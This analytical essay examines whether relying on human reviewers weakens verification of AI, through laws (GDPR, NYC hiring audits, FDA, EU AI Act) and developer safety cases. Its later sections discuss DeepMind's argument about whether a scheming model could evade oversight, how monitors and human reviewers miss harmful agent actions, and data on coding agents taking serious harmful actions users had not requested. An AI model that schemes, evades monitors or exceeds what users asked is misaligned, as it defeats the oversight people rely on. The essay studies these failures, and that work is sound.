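Manufacturers argue that supervised systems make driving safer, so regulators should not burden them with rules designed for cars that drive themselves. Part of this argument is strong. The NTSB has advocated driver-assistance technology since 1995, and automatic emergency braking can brake when a driver fails to react. But a Level 2 system, which steers and controls speed, relies on the driver as its backstop.

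Even then, the combination can be safer than a driver alone. Suppose an unassisted driver misses 5 of every 100 hazards. With assistance, the software misses 10, and the driver, now less attentive, misses 30% of those. Three hazards get past both, fewer than the five the driver would miss alone. If the software misses 20, six get past both and the combination is more dangerous. This assumes that the hazards the software misses are no harder than average for a person to spot.

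The NTSB found that driver inattention and overreliance on automation contributed to crashes of Level 2 cars in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Culver City, California, in 2018. After the Williston crash, it asked six manufacturers to develop better ways of detecting when drivers stop paying attention. Most responded with plans or descriptions of work already under way, so these manufacturers were at least treating the human backstop as something they had to maintain.

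Crash statistics could show whether the combination is safer in practice, but a simple comparison can mislead. Tesla publishes figures in which its cars travel further between crashes with driver assistance on than the average American car does. But drivers tend to use such systems on motorways, where crashes are less frequent anyway. Suppose there is one crash per million miles on motorways and four on other roads, and the system changes neither rate. If 90% of assisted miles but only 30% of other miles are on motorways, there will be 1.3 crashes per million miles with assistance and 3.1 without it. A manufacturer could advertise this system as more than twice as safe, even though it prevents no crashes. A fair comparison would look at similar drivers in similar cars on the same kinds of road, with the system on and off.

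## Laws under which a human role reduces scrutiny of the AI

Arizona required less of companies testing self-driving cars if they kept a person inside, and laws on credit, hiring and medicine contain similar exemptions. These matter to premise 3 because an exemption written by lawmakers who trust human reviewers can reduce testing even at firms that don't trust those reviewers. Such a firm may use the exemption simply because employing a reviewer costs less than meeting the requirement.

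Many laws on AI require human oversight in addition to other duties, such as assessing the system. Spatola writes that Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana are building such frameworks for public agencies, with human review alongside impact assessments and inventories of AI systems. Other laws exempt an organisation from a duty if a person is sufficiently involved in the decision.

Suppose an audit of a company's software costs $30,000 a year, a careful reviewer costs $100,000, and a reviewer who approves everything costs $5,000. If the law requires both an audit and a reviewer, the cheapest way to look compliant costs $35,000, and someone still audits the software. If the law accepts a reviewer in place of the audit, the cheapest way costs $5,000, and nobody has to audit the software. Only the second law directly rewards the company for hiring a nominal reviewer, and only if the authorities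 fail to tell her apart from a careful one.

### Decisions "based solely on automated processing"

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. A company may make such a decision only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly agreed. The company must also tell people how the system reaches its decisions, and it usually has to let them contest the result and have a human review it. These duties do not apply if an employee makes the decision, so a bank has a reason to put an employee at the end of the process.

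Data protection authorities warned in joint guidelines, revised in 2018, that a company "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement". Oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If the reviewer routinely applies the software's output without influencing the result, the decision still counts as solely automated.

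As written, these laws don't reduce scrutiny of a company whose human reviewers are only nominal. But the company is the first to judge whether its own reviewers pass the legal test, and the person it turned down rarely sees what the reviewer did.

Uber closed the accounts of some drivers from the UK and Portugal after its software flagged suspected fraud, and it said that specialist staff had looked at the cases. The drivers sued in Amsterdam, where Uber's European company is based. A district court accepted Uber's claim in 2021, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found the human role little more than symbolic, because Uber had not shown that its staff had any real influence on the outcome. In a parallel case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, the judges held that Article 22 covered automatic deductions from drivers' pay. The drivers needed more than two years to win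 even with a union's support, and someone refused a credit card is unlikely to go to that trouble.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against another way of avoiding Article 22. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. When an applicant who had been refused a loan asked how her score was calculated, SCHUFA gave her only general information. It argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, there would have been a gap in applicants' legal protection, because the agency would not have had to explain the score and the lender usually cannot explain it.

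Under the ruling, how far the score determines the outcome matters more than who acts last. The ruling doesn't set a threshold for "strongly", however. A lender can still say that its staff weigh the score against other information, and someone would have to examine many of its decisions to check.

Article 22 supports premise 3 less than it first appears to, because the duties it lifts when a human takes part are mostly duties to give individuals an explanation and a chance to object, not to verify anything. The GDPR separately requires an impact assessment when a company bases significant decisions on extensive automated evaluation of people. That provision does not contain the word "solely", so adding an employee does not remove the duty. Rejected applicants therefore lose more from a token reviewer than the authorities do. Their loss can still weaken verification indirectly, since a hundred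 contested refusals might have exposed a fault in the software.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, Article 22 would list the circumstances in which solely automated decisions are allowed, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. This could give companies less reason to use token reviewers, because they would less often need one to make a decision lawful. But companies would still have a reason to use them if people could contest only solely automated decisions.

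EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed a draft from the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, because it seemed to drop the restructuring (EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026)). The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026. Negotiations can begin only once the European Parliament adopts its own (Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026)). The original Article 22 therefore still applied in late November.

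### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 comes closer to lifting verification requirements when a human is involved. It bans employers from using certain automated hiring and promotion tools that have not had an independent bias audit in the past year. Employers must also publish the audit results and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the detailed rules and has enforced the law since July 2023 (DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*).

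The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". DCWP read these words narrowly. Under its rule, an employer needs an audit only if it does one of the following:

- relies on the tool's score or ranking alone;
- gives the score more weight than any other criterion;
- uses the score to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's judgement.

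During the rule-making, the research institute Data & Society objected that this seemed to cover only tools that replace human judgement entirely or predominantly, although the tools employers use typically do not make the final choice (*Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*). Two employers using identical software can now have different duties, depending on how they describe their own procedures.

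Suppose 500 people apply for a job, the software scores them, and a manager interviews the top 30. She then gives the interview a weight of 70% and the score 30%. The employer can say that the interview counts for more than the score, which is true for the 30 people she met, but the other 470 were rejected because of the score alone. K.C. Halm, a lawyer quoted in Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law*, said that such screening arguably brings an employer back under the law, but the rule doesn't specify how many applicants a tool may discard first.

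For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023 as job-seekers would, spending up to half an hour on each. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit. The sample came largely from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about shops or warehouses.

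No audit was found for 95% of these employers, but outsiders cannot tell how many of them broke the law. Some may use no such tool, may never have heard of the law, or may have put the audit where nobody could find it. Others may have decided that their people have enough influence to take the tool outside the rule. The study calls this uncertainty "null compliance".

### How many employers relied on human discretion?

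Some employers skipped audits by citing their human decision-makers. Paul White, an auditor, told Fleischer-Black in 2023 that several of his clients put their audits aside after DCWP published its final definition that April, explaining that they had "enough substantial human involvement". Two lawyers described other companies that took the same position. Hilke Schellmann, a journalist who investigates hiring software, said many employers were using this loophole (Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024)).

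White's account is unusually good evidence for premise 3 because the same companies had been preparing audits and stopped after the rule changed, giving the human role as their reason. General carelessness would not explain that sequence. But the account is one auditor's recollection of a few clients, and the employers could have stopped simply because the rule's definition excused them, without believing that their recruiters caught biased scores.

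Nobody knows what share of the missing audits this accounts for. When *Null Compliance*'s researchers and Consumer Reports wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law did not apply to them. Even if all 23 meant that humans made their decisions, they would be only about 6% of the sample, and some may have had no such software. One employer used these tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in the city.

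Fear of lawsuits is another explanation. The audits compare how often a tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If 50% of men and 35% of women pass, the ratio is 0.7, below the 0.8 that American authorities treat as a warning of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, but a published figure of 0.7 could help someone sue. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the audits that *Null Compliance* examined were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study, however, thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall short. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it, so some employers had tested their tools but withheld the results.

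Weak enforcement must also have contributed. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached DCWP, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller found at least 17 potential problems in the same companies.

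Those 17 do not measure how many employers escaped the law by pointing to a human, because all 32 companies had already published audits. Timko and Schmidt, who work for DCI, a consultancy that prepares such audits, point this out in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Employers also have little need to point to a human if they expect no inspection. DCWP told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and declined to study why it received so few complaints.

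Dropping the audit also removed only a modest check. The required audit measures whether a tool favours some groups over others, so an employer can pass it with software that judges everybody equally badly. White added that employers must check their hiring for bias whether or not they use AI. Local Law 144 therefore shows that a human role can lead firms to drop an audit, but not that applicants lost much protection as a result.

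### Colorado's presumption of influence

Colorado's law on automated decisions, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, applies only when a tool is used to "materially influence" a consequential decision such as hiring or firing. In August 2026 the state's attorney general proposed rules with two possible definitions of that phrase and scheduled a hearing for 26 October. Under the first, the law would cover almost any AI output that has more than a trivial effect. Under the second, it would not cover a tool if other, independent factors played a significantly larger role. *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026), by Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, notes that the second definition gives employers room to argue that a human's own analysis drove the decision.

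Colorado's draft rules, unlike New York's rule, would presume that the AI influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw its score or recommendation about a person and the outcome agreed with it. A manager who approves every recommendation would trigger this presumption each time, so nominal human review would no longer automatically qualify the employer for an exemption. A careful manager who independently reached the same conclusion as the AI would also trigger it. Agreement alone, like an override rate, can't distinguish the two managers, so the employer would have to produce evidence that the decision was independent.

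The draft also describes the human review that a rejected applicant may demand. Where feasible, the reviewer must not have made the original decision or work under the person who did. She must be trained, have the authority to reverse the result, and do the review without AI. The employer would have to record what evidence she had and whether she approved, changed or overrode the output. An auditor could use these records to estimate the share of errors she catches.

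The version of the law that Colorado passed in 2024 required impact assessments and a risk management programme. Legislators removed both of these duties to examine the system before the law took effect, but they kept human review, which the 2024 version had also offered on appeal. There is no evidence that they dropped the assessments because they trusted the reviewers, and opposition from business is a simpler explanation.

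### Clinical software that a doctor can check

American medical law contains the clearest exemption from verification. Software that helps diagnose or treat disease can count as a medical device, and its maker may have to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it is safe and effective before selling it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some software from the definition of a device. To qualify, the software must support a health professional and let her "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that she is not meant to "rely primarily" on them. It also cannot analyse medical images or certain signals, so the exemption would not cover a tool like the one in the mammogram experiment.

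A program that suggests an antibiotic could qualify if it displays the guideline, the patient's test results and the reasons for its choice, but probably would not if it gave only the drug's name. The law thus gives developers an incentive to provide the information that nominal reviewers often lack.

But the exemption depends on what the doctor is able and expected to do, and doesn't require anyone to check whether she does it. A hospital can install software with an excellent explanation screen that no doctor opens, and the product remains exempt. Congress allowed the FDA to bring such software back under regulation if it finds that serious harm is reasonably likely, but the agency would first have to learn of the problem.

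The FDA has relaxed its position on software that gives a human reviewer a single recommendation. In its 2022 guidance, the agency warned that people are more likely to defer to software when it presents one answer instead of several options, and it generally treated software with a single specific output as a regulated device. In January 2026 guidance, it said it would not enforce device rules against software that makes a single recommendation, provided only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

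Allowing software to recommend a single option makes sense when a guideline permits only one treatment, since invented alternatives would not help. But someone has to decide that only one option is appropriate, and an AI system that is wrong about the patient may present its mistake as the only appropriate option. The doctor can then only accept or refuse it. The FDA still doubts that professionals can review recommendations properly in emergencies, when they have little time, so it has not assumed that a doctor's presence is always enough.

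This exemption removes more verification than any other discussed here. It is also the best justified, because many exempt programs offer little more than a reference book does, and a doctor can check them in much the same way.

### A liability shield for tools that professionals use

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in the US Senate in June 2025. The bill would protect AI developers from civil lawsuits over their products' errors when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the product to serve a client. It will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

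To qualify for the protection, developers would have to publish a model card, which describes how they trained and tested the system, and a specification of how it is supposed to behave. They would also have to tell professionals about known failures and keep the documents up to date. The protection would not cover recklessness or deliberate misconduct.

The bill is based on the assumption that a professional who understands a tool's limits can decide when to rely on it. The developer's immunity does not depend on whether she checked the answer that harmed her client. A lawyer who pastes an invented precedent into a court filing without reading it would still have used the tool professionally, so the developer could keep its immunity while she faced the malpractice claim. Unlike a clerk whose employer rewards speed, though, she has a strong reason to check, because she is liable herself.

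It is uncertain whether developers would verify less under the bill. It waives no test and would require some developers to publish more about their testing than they do now, but it would also remove one financial reason to make the tests demanding. In the economic model of the doctor and the developer, a developer that bears no liability still invests in accuracy if buyers can observe it, so much would depend on whether doctors could learn from a model card how often the system fails. The bill does at least require information from the developer in addition to a professional's presence.

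### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems in addition to other duties. Article 14 requires that these systems be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Article 9 separately requires risk management, and Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A company that sells software for sorting job applications cannot skip accuracy testing just because a recruiter will approve the results.

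Providers could still substitute human review for safer design in their risk assessments. Article 9 requires them to remove risks through design as far as technically feasible, and to control those they cannot eliminate. Human review is an obvious control. A provider that overestimates what reviewers catch may judge the remaining risk acceptable and stop improving the software. Boeing's assumption about pilots similarly lowered the standard for MCAS.

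The Act also exempts a system from the high-risk duties, even in a sensitive field such as education or employment, if it poses no significant risk, for example because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision (Article 6(3)). One qualifying case is software that detects deviations from earlier patterns of decisions and is not meant to "replace or influence the previously completed human assessment, without proper human review". A tool that compares a teacher's finished marks with her usual standard and flags odd ones could qualify.

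This exemption rewards nominal human involvement much less than New York's rule does, because the human has to do the work before the AI reviews it. A teacher who only approved marks proposed by software would not have completed her own assessment. The exemption also never applies to systems that profile people, which rules out most software that scores job applicants. Its weakness is that providers decide whether their own systems qualify. The Act requires them to document that judgement and register the system in an EU database, so the authorities at least know where to look. In 2025 the Commission proposed ending registration for exempt systems, but the Council's negotiating position of March 2026 restored it.

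The EU adopted the AI part of the Omnibus on 29 June 2026, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* lists amendments on staff training in AI, conformity assessment, supervised test environments and the duties for high-risk systems. For human oversight, the delay matters most. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the high-risk duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The delay applies to both testing and oversight, so it favours neither. Because of it, nobody can yet observe whether companies subject to both duties take both seriously.

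### Regulators who doubt the reviewer

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, does not share the confidence that some exemptions express. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists 12 common assumptions that it considers flawed:

- **About the technology:** a system will only meet the conditions its designers planned for, and it will hand unusual cases to a person.
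- **About people working with it:** automation does not affect their judgement; a decision is not automated if someone supervises it; reviewers have the authority to decide; humans and machines do better together; reviewers have adequate means to override the system; explanations improve oversight; and oversight can make up for the system's defects.
- **About the reviewers:** they know what to do, they are able to do it, and their intentions fit the role.

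The word "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR appeals to companies because of the assumption that a decision is not automated if a human supervises it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) argues that if people accept an output mainly because it came from the system, the process is in effect automated. It wants organisations to presume that the system is operating on its own where reviewers rely heavily on its recommendations. The EDPS states that its document does not interpret the law, so this advice does not change what Article 22 covers.

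The EDPS comes close to stating premise 3 when it discusses system defects. It warns that relying on people can "discourage proper system validation" and that organisations may give testing a lower priority because they expect reviewers to find the faults. Its example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments in some cases. The providers had relied on oncologists to catch such errors, but many doctors lacked the time, the tools or enough understanding of the system to challenge it. This is good evidence that the oncologists' review was a weaker safeguard than the providers assumed, but the EDPS doesn't show that IBM would have tested the system more thoroughly without it.

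Experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre bear directly on New York's exemption. They tested hiring and lending decisions with 1,400 professionals, some of whom received recommendations from an AI system, either a version designed to reduce bias or one that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests before fairness. If recruiters in New York behave similarly, their discretion is a poor replacement for a bias audit, even when they exercise it sincerely.

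Between 2014 and 2019, employment offices in Poland used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different amounts of help. Advisers were formally allowed to override it, but some local managers discouraged or forbade this. If the only legal test were whether advisers had the power to change a classification, this would have counted as human decision-making.

### The case for exemptions

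Lawmakers still have good reasons to ask less of some systems when a person is in charge, because a competent professional can catch a system's mistakes. The child-welfare call workers described earlier had their own information about each family and were less likely to follow scores that were wrong. Similarly, a pharmacist who can work out a dose herself can check the one a program suggests. If regulators examined every such program as though no pharmacist would check its output, hospitals would wait longer for useful tools, and small developers might never sell them.

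An official review of a medical program is less useful when doctors already catch most of the program's errors. Suppose the program would make 100 harmful errors a year, and a review before sale would eliminate half of them. If doctors catch 90% of the errors, ten would reach patients without the official review and five with it, so the review prevents five cases of harm. If doctors catch only 20%, the review prevents 40. Preventing five cases might not justify delaying a helpful product by a year, but preventing 40 could well justify it.

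The case for an exemption therefore depends on the catch rate, but none of the exemptions discussed here requires anyone to measure it. They rely instead on stand-ins such as a professional licence, a visible explanation or the weight an employer says it gives to a score. The employer's description of its own decision-making is the hardest of these to check, and also the easiest to adjust. The visible explanation is probably the most useful because an inspector can check the product for it.

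Exemptions can also improve human review. If Colorado adopts its second test, an employer that wants to stay exempt will need proof that its managers reach their own conclusions. Fisher Phillips already advises clients to record when decision-makers form a judgement, what independent information they look at and what authority they have to override the software. Some employers will give managers more time and better files, while others will add a box for managers to tick to confirm that they considered the application independently.

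## Human oversight in AI developers' own safety arguments

Lawmakers decide whether an employer can rely on a human reviewer instead of an audit, but the leading AI developers largely make that choice themselves when they argue that a new model is safe enough to use. Alignment matters most for these developers' models, which can work alone for hours and increasingly help build their successors.

Some developers set out these arguments as safety cases, a method that older safety-critical industries use. A safety case starts with a broad claim, such as "this model cannot cause severe harm", and breaks it into smaller claims that evidence can support. Each step needs a reason why the smaller claims establish the larger one. Reviewers then look for "defeaters", specific doubts that would undermine a step if correct. The developer should answer every defeater, or estimate the remaining risk and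 explain why it is acceptable.

### The step that depends on people

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, covering use inside the company. DeepMind did not try to prove that the model was aligned, which would have been harder. It argued that even a misaligned Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming:

1. To cause severe harm this way, a model would need two abilities. One is stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans. The other is basic situational awareness, which includes knowing facts about itself and its surroundings and using them to get what it wants.
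2. Judging by its results on test tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.
3. Therefore, it cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

The first step sets a very high threshold for stealth because it assumes that "[h]umans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm." DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over a company. If a company oversees its AI at least as well, the AI would have to match the skill of those few employees to cause such harm.

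This premise determines how good a test result has to be. Suppose stealth could be scored from 0 to 100, and the most skilled humans scored 90 and the model 60. The model is well short of defeating the company's oversight if that takes a score of 90, but its score is alarming if 50 is enough. Boeing's assumption about pilots similarly affected the standard for MCAS.

The safety case could still hold without the premise, because DeepMind claimed that a model needs both abilities to be dangerous. If so, a model with no situational awareness could not cause severe harm by scheming, however poor the oversight. But without the premise, DeepMind would have to rely on its tests of situational awareness alone.

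DeepMind listed several objections to its own reasoning. An AI may act faster than people can follow, have more opportunities to do harm than an employee, or be so good at programming that its overseers cannot understand its work. AI may also write more code than staff can review, and economic pressure may lead a developer to settle for weaker oversight. DeepMind considered these objections important but expected its safety case to hold in the near future.

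### What outside reviewers made of it

In April 2026, six specialists in safety engineering, machine learning and AI governance published *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They came from SaferAI, the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce and City St George's, University of London, and each spent about a day a week on the review for three months.

The reviewers used a method called Assurance 2.0. Each first read the safety case alone and noted concerns. The team then searched every step for defeaters (reasons it might be wrong), worked out how the model might cause harm, and weighed the test results. They also wrote "counter-cases", structured arguments that the conclusion does not follow. To offset authors' tendency to favour their own arguments, the reviewers tried to show that the system was unsafe.

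DeepMind labelled its evidence for the premise about people "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers found neither, only a short paragraph that they called an "intuitive analogy" between AI systems and employees. The analogy works only if ordinary oversight has prevented severe harm by insiders, the company oversees AI at least as closely as it oversees people, and AI resembles people in the ways that matter for oversight. The reviewers concluded that DeepMind had established none of these conditions.

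They offered two main counterexamples to the first. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. In both cases, a single bad change got past ordinary checks without exceptional stealth.

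These examples weaken the premise but do not refute it. DeepMind's safety case did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers chose their own threshold, which included losses above $1 billion. Knight Capital lost less than that. In other work, DeepMind had described severe harms as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity", and even the CrowdStrike outage might not qualify. Both cases were also accidents, so they show that a harmful change can escape detection, but not that a saboteur, the threat DeepMind was considering, could rely on that happening.

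A third case fits the premise better, but the review mentions it only briefly. The French bank Société Générale lost billions of euros in 2008 because one of its traders, working under ordinary oversight, had deliberately hidden enormous unauthorised bets.

In one of the counter-cases, reviewers argue that DeepMind's reliance on human oversight was unjustified because DeepMind had not said who would check the model's work, what authority they would have or how quickly they could step in. The reviewers add that people are unlikely to keep up with the volume of AI output, and that they tend to trust AI more and check it less over time. They also cite a DeepMind test in which current models swayed people's decisions without detection 35–56% of the time. That figure is more worrying than the historical examples because it comes from people dealing with AI, though the test measured persuasion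 rather than how well people review code.

The reviewers also describe a hypothetical failure without scheming. A coding assistant changes some settings, a colleague approves the change without noticing that it makes an outage more likely, and Google's cloud service later fails under normal load. A safety case about scheming does not cover this failure, but a company that counted on the same colleague to stop a scheming model would be relying on someone who had missed an ordinary mistake.

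They also judged that the tests gave only weak support to the other half of the argument, the claim that the model lacked enough situational awareness to be dangerous in real use. Nine of the 11 tests were variations on one task, and a model might not need much awareness if its users supplied the relevant information.

DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft, but the published review contains no reply from the company. The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing the safety case and called it unusually explicit. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to decide on deployment or written it purely as research. If it was purely research, DeepMind did not rely on the premise to release anything with less evidence.

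Their standard was also very demanding, since they noted that systems capable of severe harm typically need failure probabilities of around one in a billion, which no known method can establish by testing behaviour alone. DeepMind could not have met that standard by running more tests of the same kind. The safety case did rely on confidence in human oversight where it should have had some evidence of safety, but there is no sign that DeepMind studied alignment less as a result. The clearer harm is that the premise made DeepMind's stealth results look more reassuring than they were.

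### What "supervised" means at Anthropic

The reviewers warned of circularity when AI helps write the software that later oversees AI. A developer can quickly come to depend on AI-written code. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote over 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic says its engineers direct and review much of this work instead of typing it themselves.

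The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic cautions that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, but the extra code still needs review. If an engineer used to spend an hour a day reading colleagues' changes, reading eight times as much with the same care would take the whole working day.

Anthropic acknowledges that human code review has become a bottleneck. This is mildly reassuring because it suggests that reviewers are not approving everything instantly, but it also puts pressure on them to hurry. Anthropic has added an automated Claude reviewer that reads proposed changes before they merge. A retrospective test found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, which Anthropic's engineers had missed. However, when Claude both writes and reviews the code, it may overlook the same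 errors in both roles.

Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic rated AI's role in its research and development on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. At AL4, the "leads" level, the AI can do most of a task from a broad instruction while a human supervises. By August 2026, Claude "led" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Over 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, where AI at least does large parts of a task under close human direction.

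The scale describes who does the work, not how many of the AI's errors the supervisor catches. Two teams could both be at AL4 even if one supervisor reran every experiment and the other read only the summary. The second supervisor would still choose the task, but the results would get little more scrutiny than at AL5.

Automated systems do most of the routine checking. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August, and an online monitor checked every action before it took effect. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000. That is over 21,000 blocks in a month with more than a billion decisions. A second system checked activity afterwards and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of these, or one in 2,000, reached a human.

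People see more than those 50 transcripts, because the engineers who set the agents' tasks also see some of the agents' work. But a reader who took "a human supervises" to mean that someone checks each action would be badly mistaken. The figures don't show how many harmful actions the monitors missed, so a low block rate is as ambiguous as a low override rate.

Supervisors may also become less able to judge the work. In an earlier study of its engineers, Anthropic asked how they would maintain their technical expertise. One employee quoted in *When AI builds itself* had not written any code for about five months. Another described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". These are two people's impressions, but someone who has lost track of a project is poorly equipped to judge whether to approve changes to it.

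Even good supervision would not settle whether automated research is safe. In a May review, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, found that the section on AI research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. One of METR's objections was that the section overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. The presence of a human therefore shows only that research is not fully automated, not that it is proceeding at a pace people can control. METR also found that Anthropic's survey of how people used its model provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions.

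### How often users approve what a coding agent asks

Anthropic has published much better evidence about how its customers oversee AI than about how its own supervisors do. Its programming agent, Claude Code, used to ask by default before running a command or changing a file. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company said that asking "keeps users safe", but warned that people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying attention.

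Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approved 97% of permission requests. This rate alone does not prove carelessness, since most commands are probably harmless. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they were willing to refuse some things. Many had also stopped the agent from asking so often, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission requests altogether.

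To measure the catch rate, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were taking part in a study, but not what it was measuring. They rejected the command in 13.6% of cases, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The published totals make it possible to work out how often the two agreed:

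| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both safeguards would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone, because the testers caught about 5% of what the check missed. The share of dangerous commands the testers rejected also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

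This catch rate is lower than any in the two medical experiments with wrong advice. Programmers at work may catch more, because the testers had no project of their own to protect. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since fewer interruptions make its product more useful. The company doesn't report how many safe commands the check blocked in the same study, and a check that blocked nearly everything would also have a high catch rate.

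Data from real use suggest the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those using the automated check. These data are harder to interpret, however, because users could choose between the two modes and may have chosen differently for risky work.

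Anthropic responded by largely replacing the human step. On 14 August, the automated check became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several individual and team plans. On 22 October, the company announced that it would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after the check blocks it three times in a row or 20 times in a session. Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems. People may review a few important decisions more carefully than hundreds of small ones, but the study did not test this.

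The episode supports premise 1 and counts against a simple version of premise 3. Anthropic tested approvals despite its confidence in them and published a very unflattering result. It also had the safety company Apollo Research attack the new check with synthetic examples, and improvements reduced the miss rate on those attacks from 12% to 7%. But an automated check, like a human one, judges the agent's actions one at a time. These results are evidence about the safeguard, not about Claude's alignment.

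### Users who must supervise while they work

Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi blame failures like those of the testers mainly on how companies design and deploy agents. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, they argue that users, developers and the organisations that deploy agents should share the work of oversight, but that almost all of it falls on users. Companies tell users to review the output without giving them adequate means to do so.

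A programmer using an agent wants to finish her own task but must also judge whether each of the agent's steps is safe. To judge a step properly, she has to remember the plan, know what the agent has already done, understand the tool it is about to use and foresee the consequences. Meanwhile, the agent produces reasoning, code and messages faster than she can read them. AI developers mostly judge agents by their speed, accuracy and amount of work completed, so developers have little reason to slow the agent down for her.

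The three researchers expect the supervisor to get worse at her job over time. They draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "irony of automation", in which Bainbridge observed that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets and the less prepared the operator is when it fails. They summarise their own version as "oversight degrades the overseer". The testers' decline within a single session fits the part of this argument about attention, but it isn't evidence of a lasting loss of skill, for which the evidence on AI agents is still early.

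One objection is that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi reply that search engine users have something to evaluate, whereas an agent's user is asked to authorise an action within a long plan that is already under way. They also answer the objection that better explanations and logs would solve the problem. They agree that these would help, but say that people rarely read explanations closely, that explanations can be wrong, and that a better interface will not relieve users' exhaustion.

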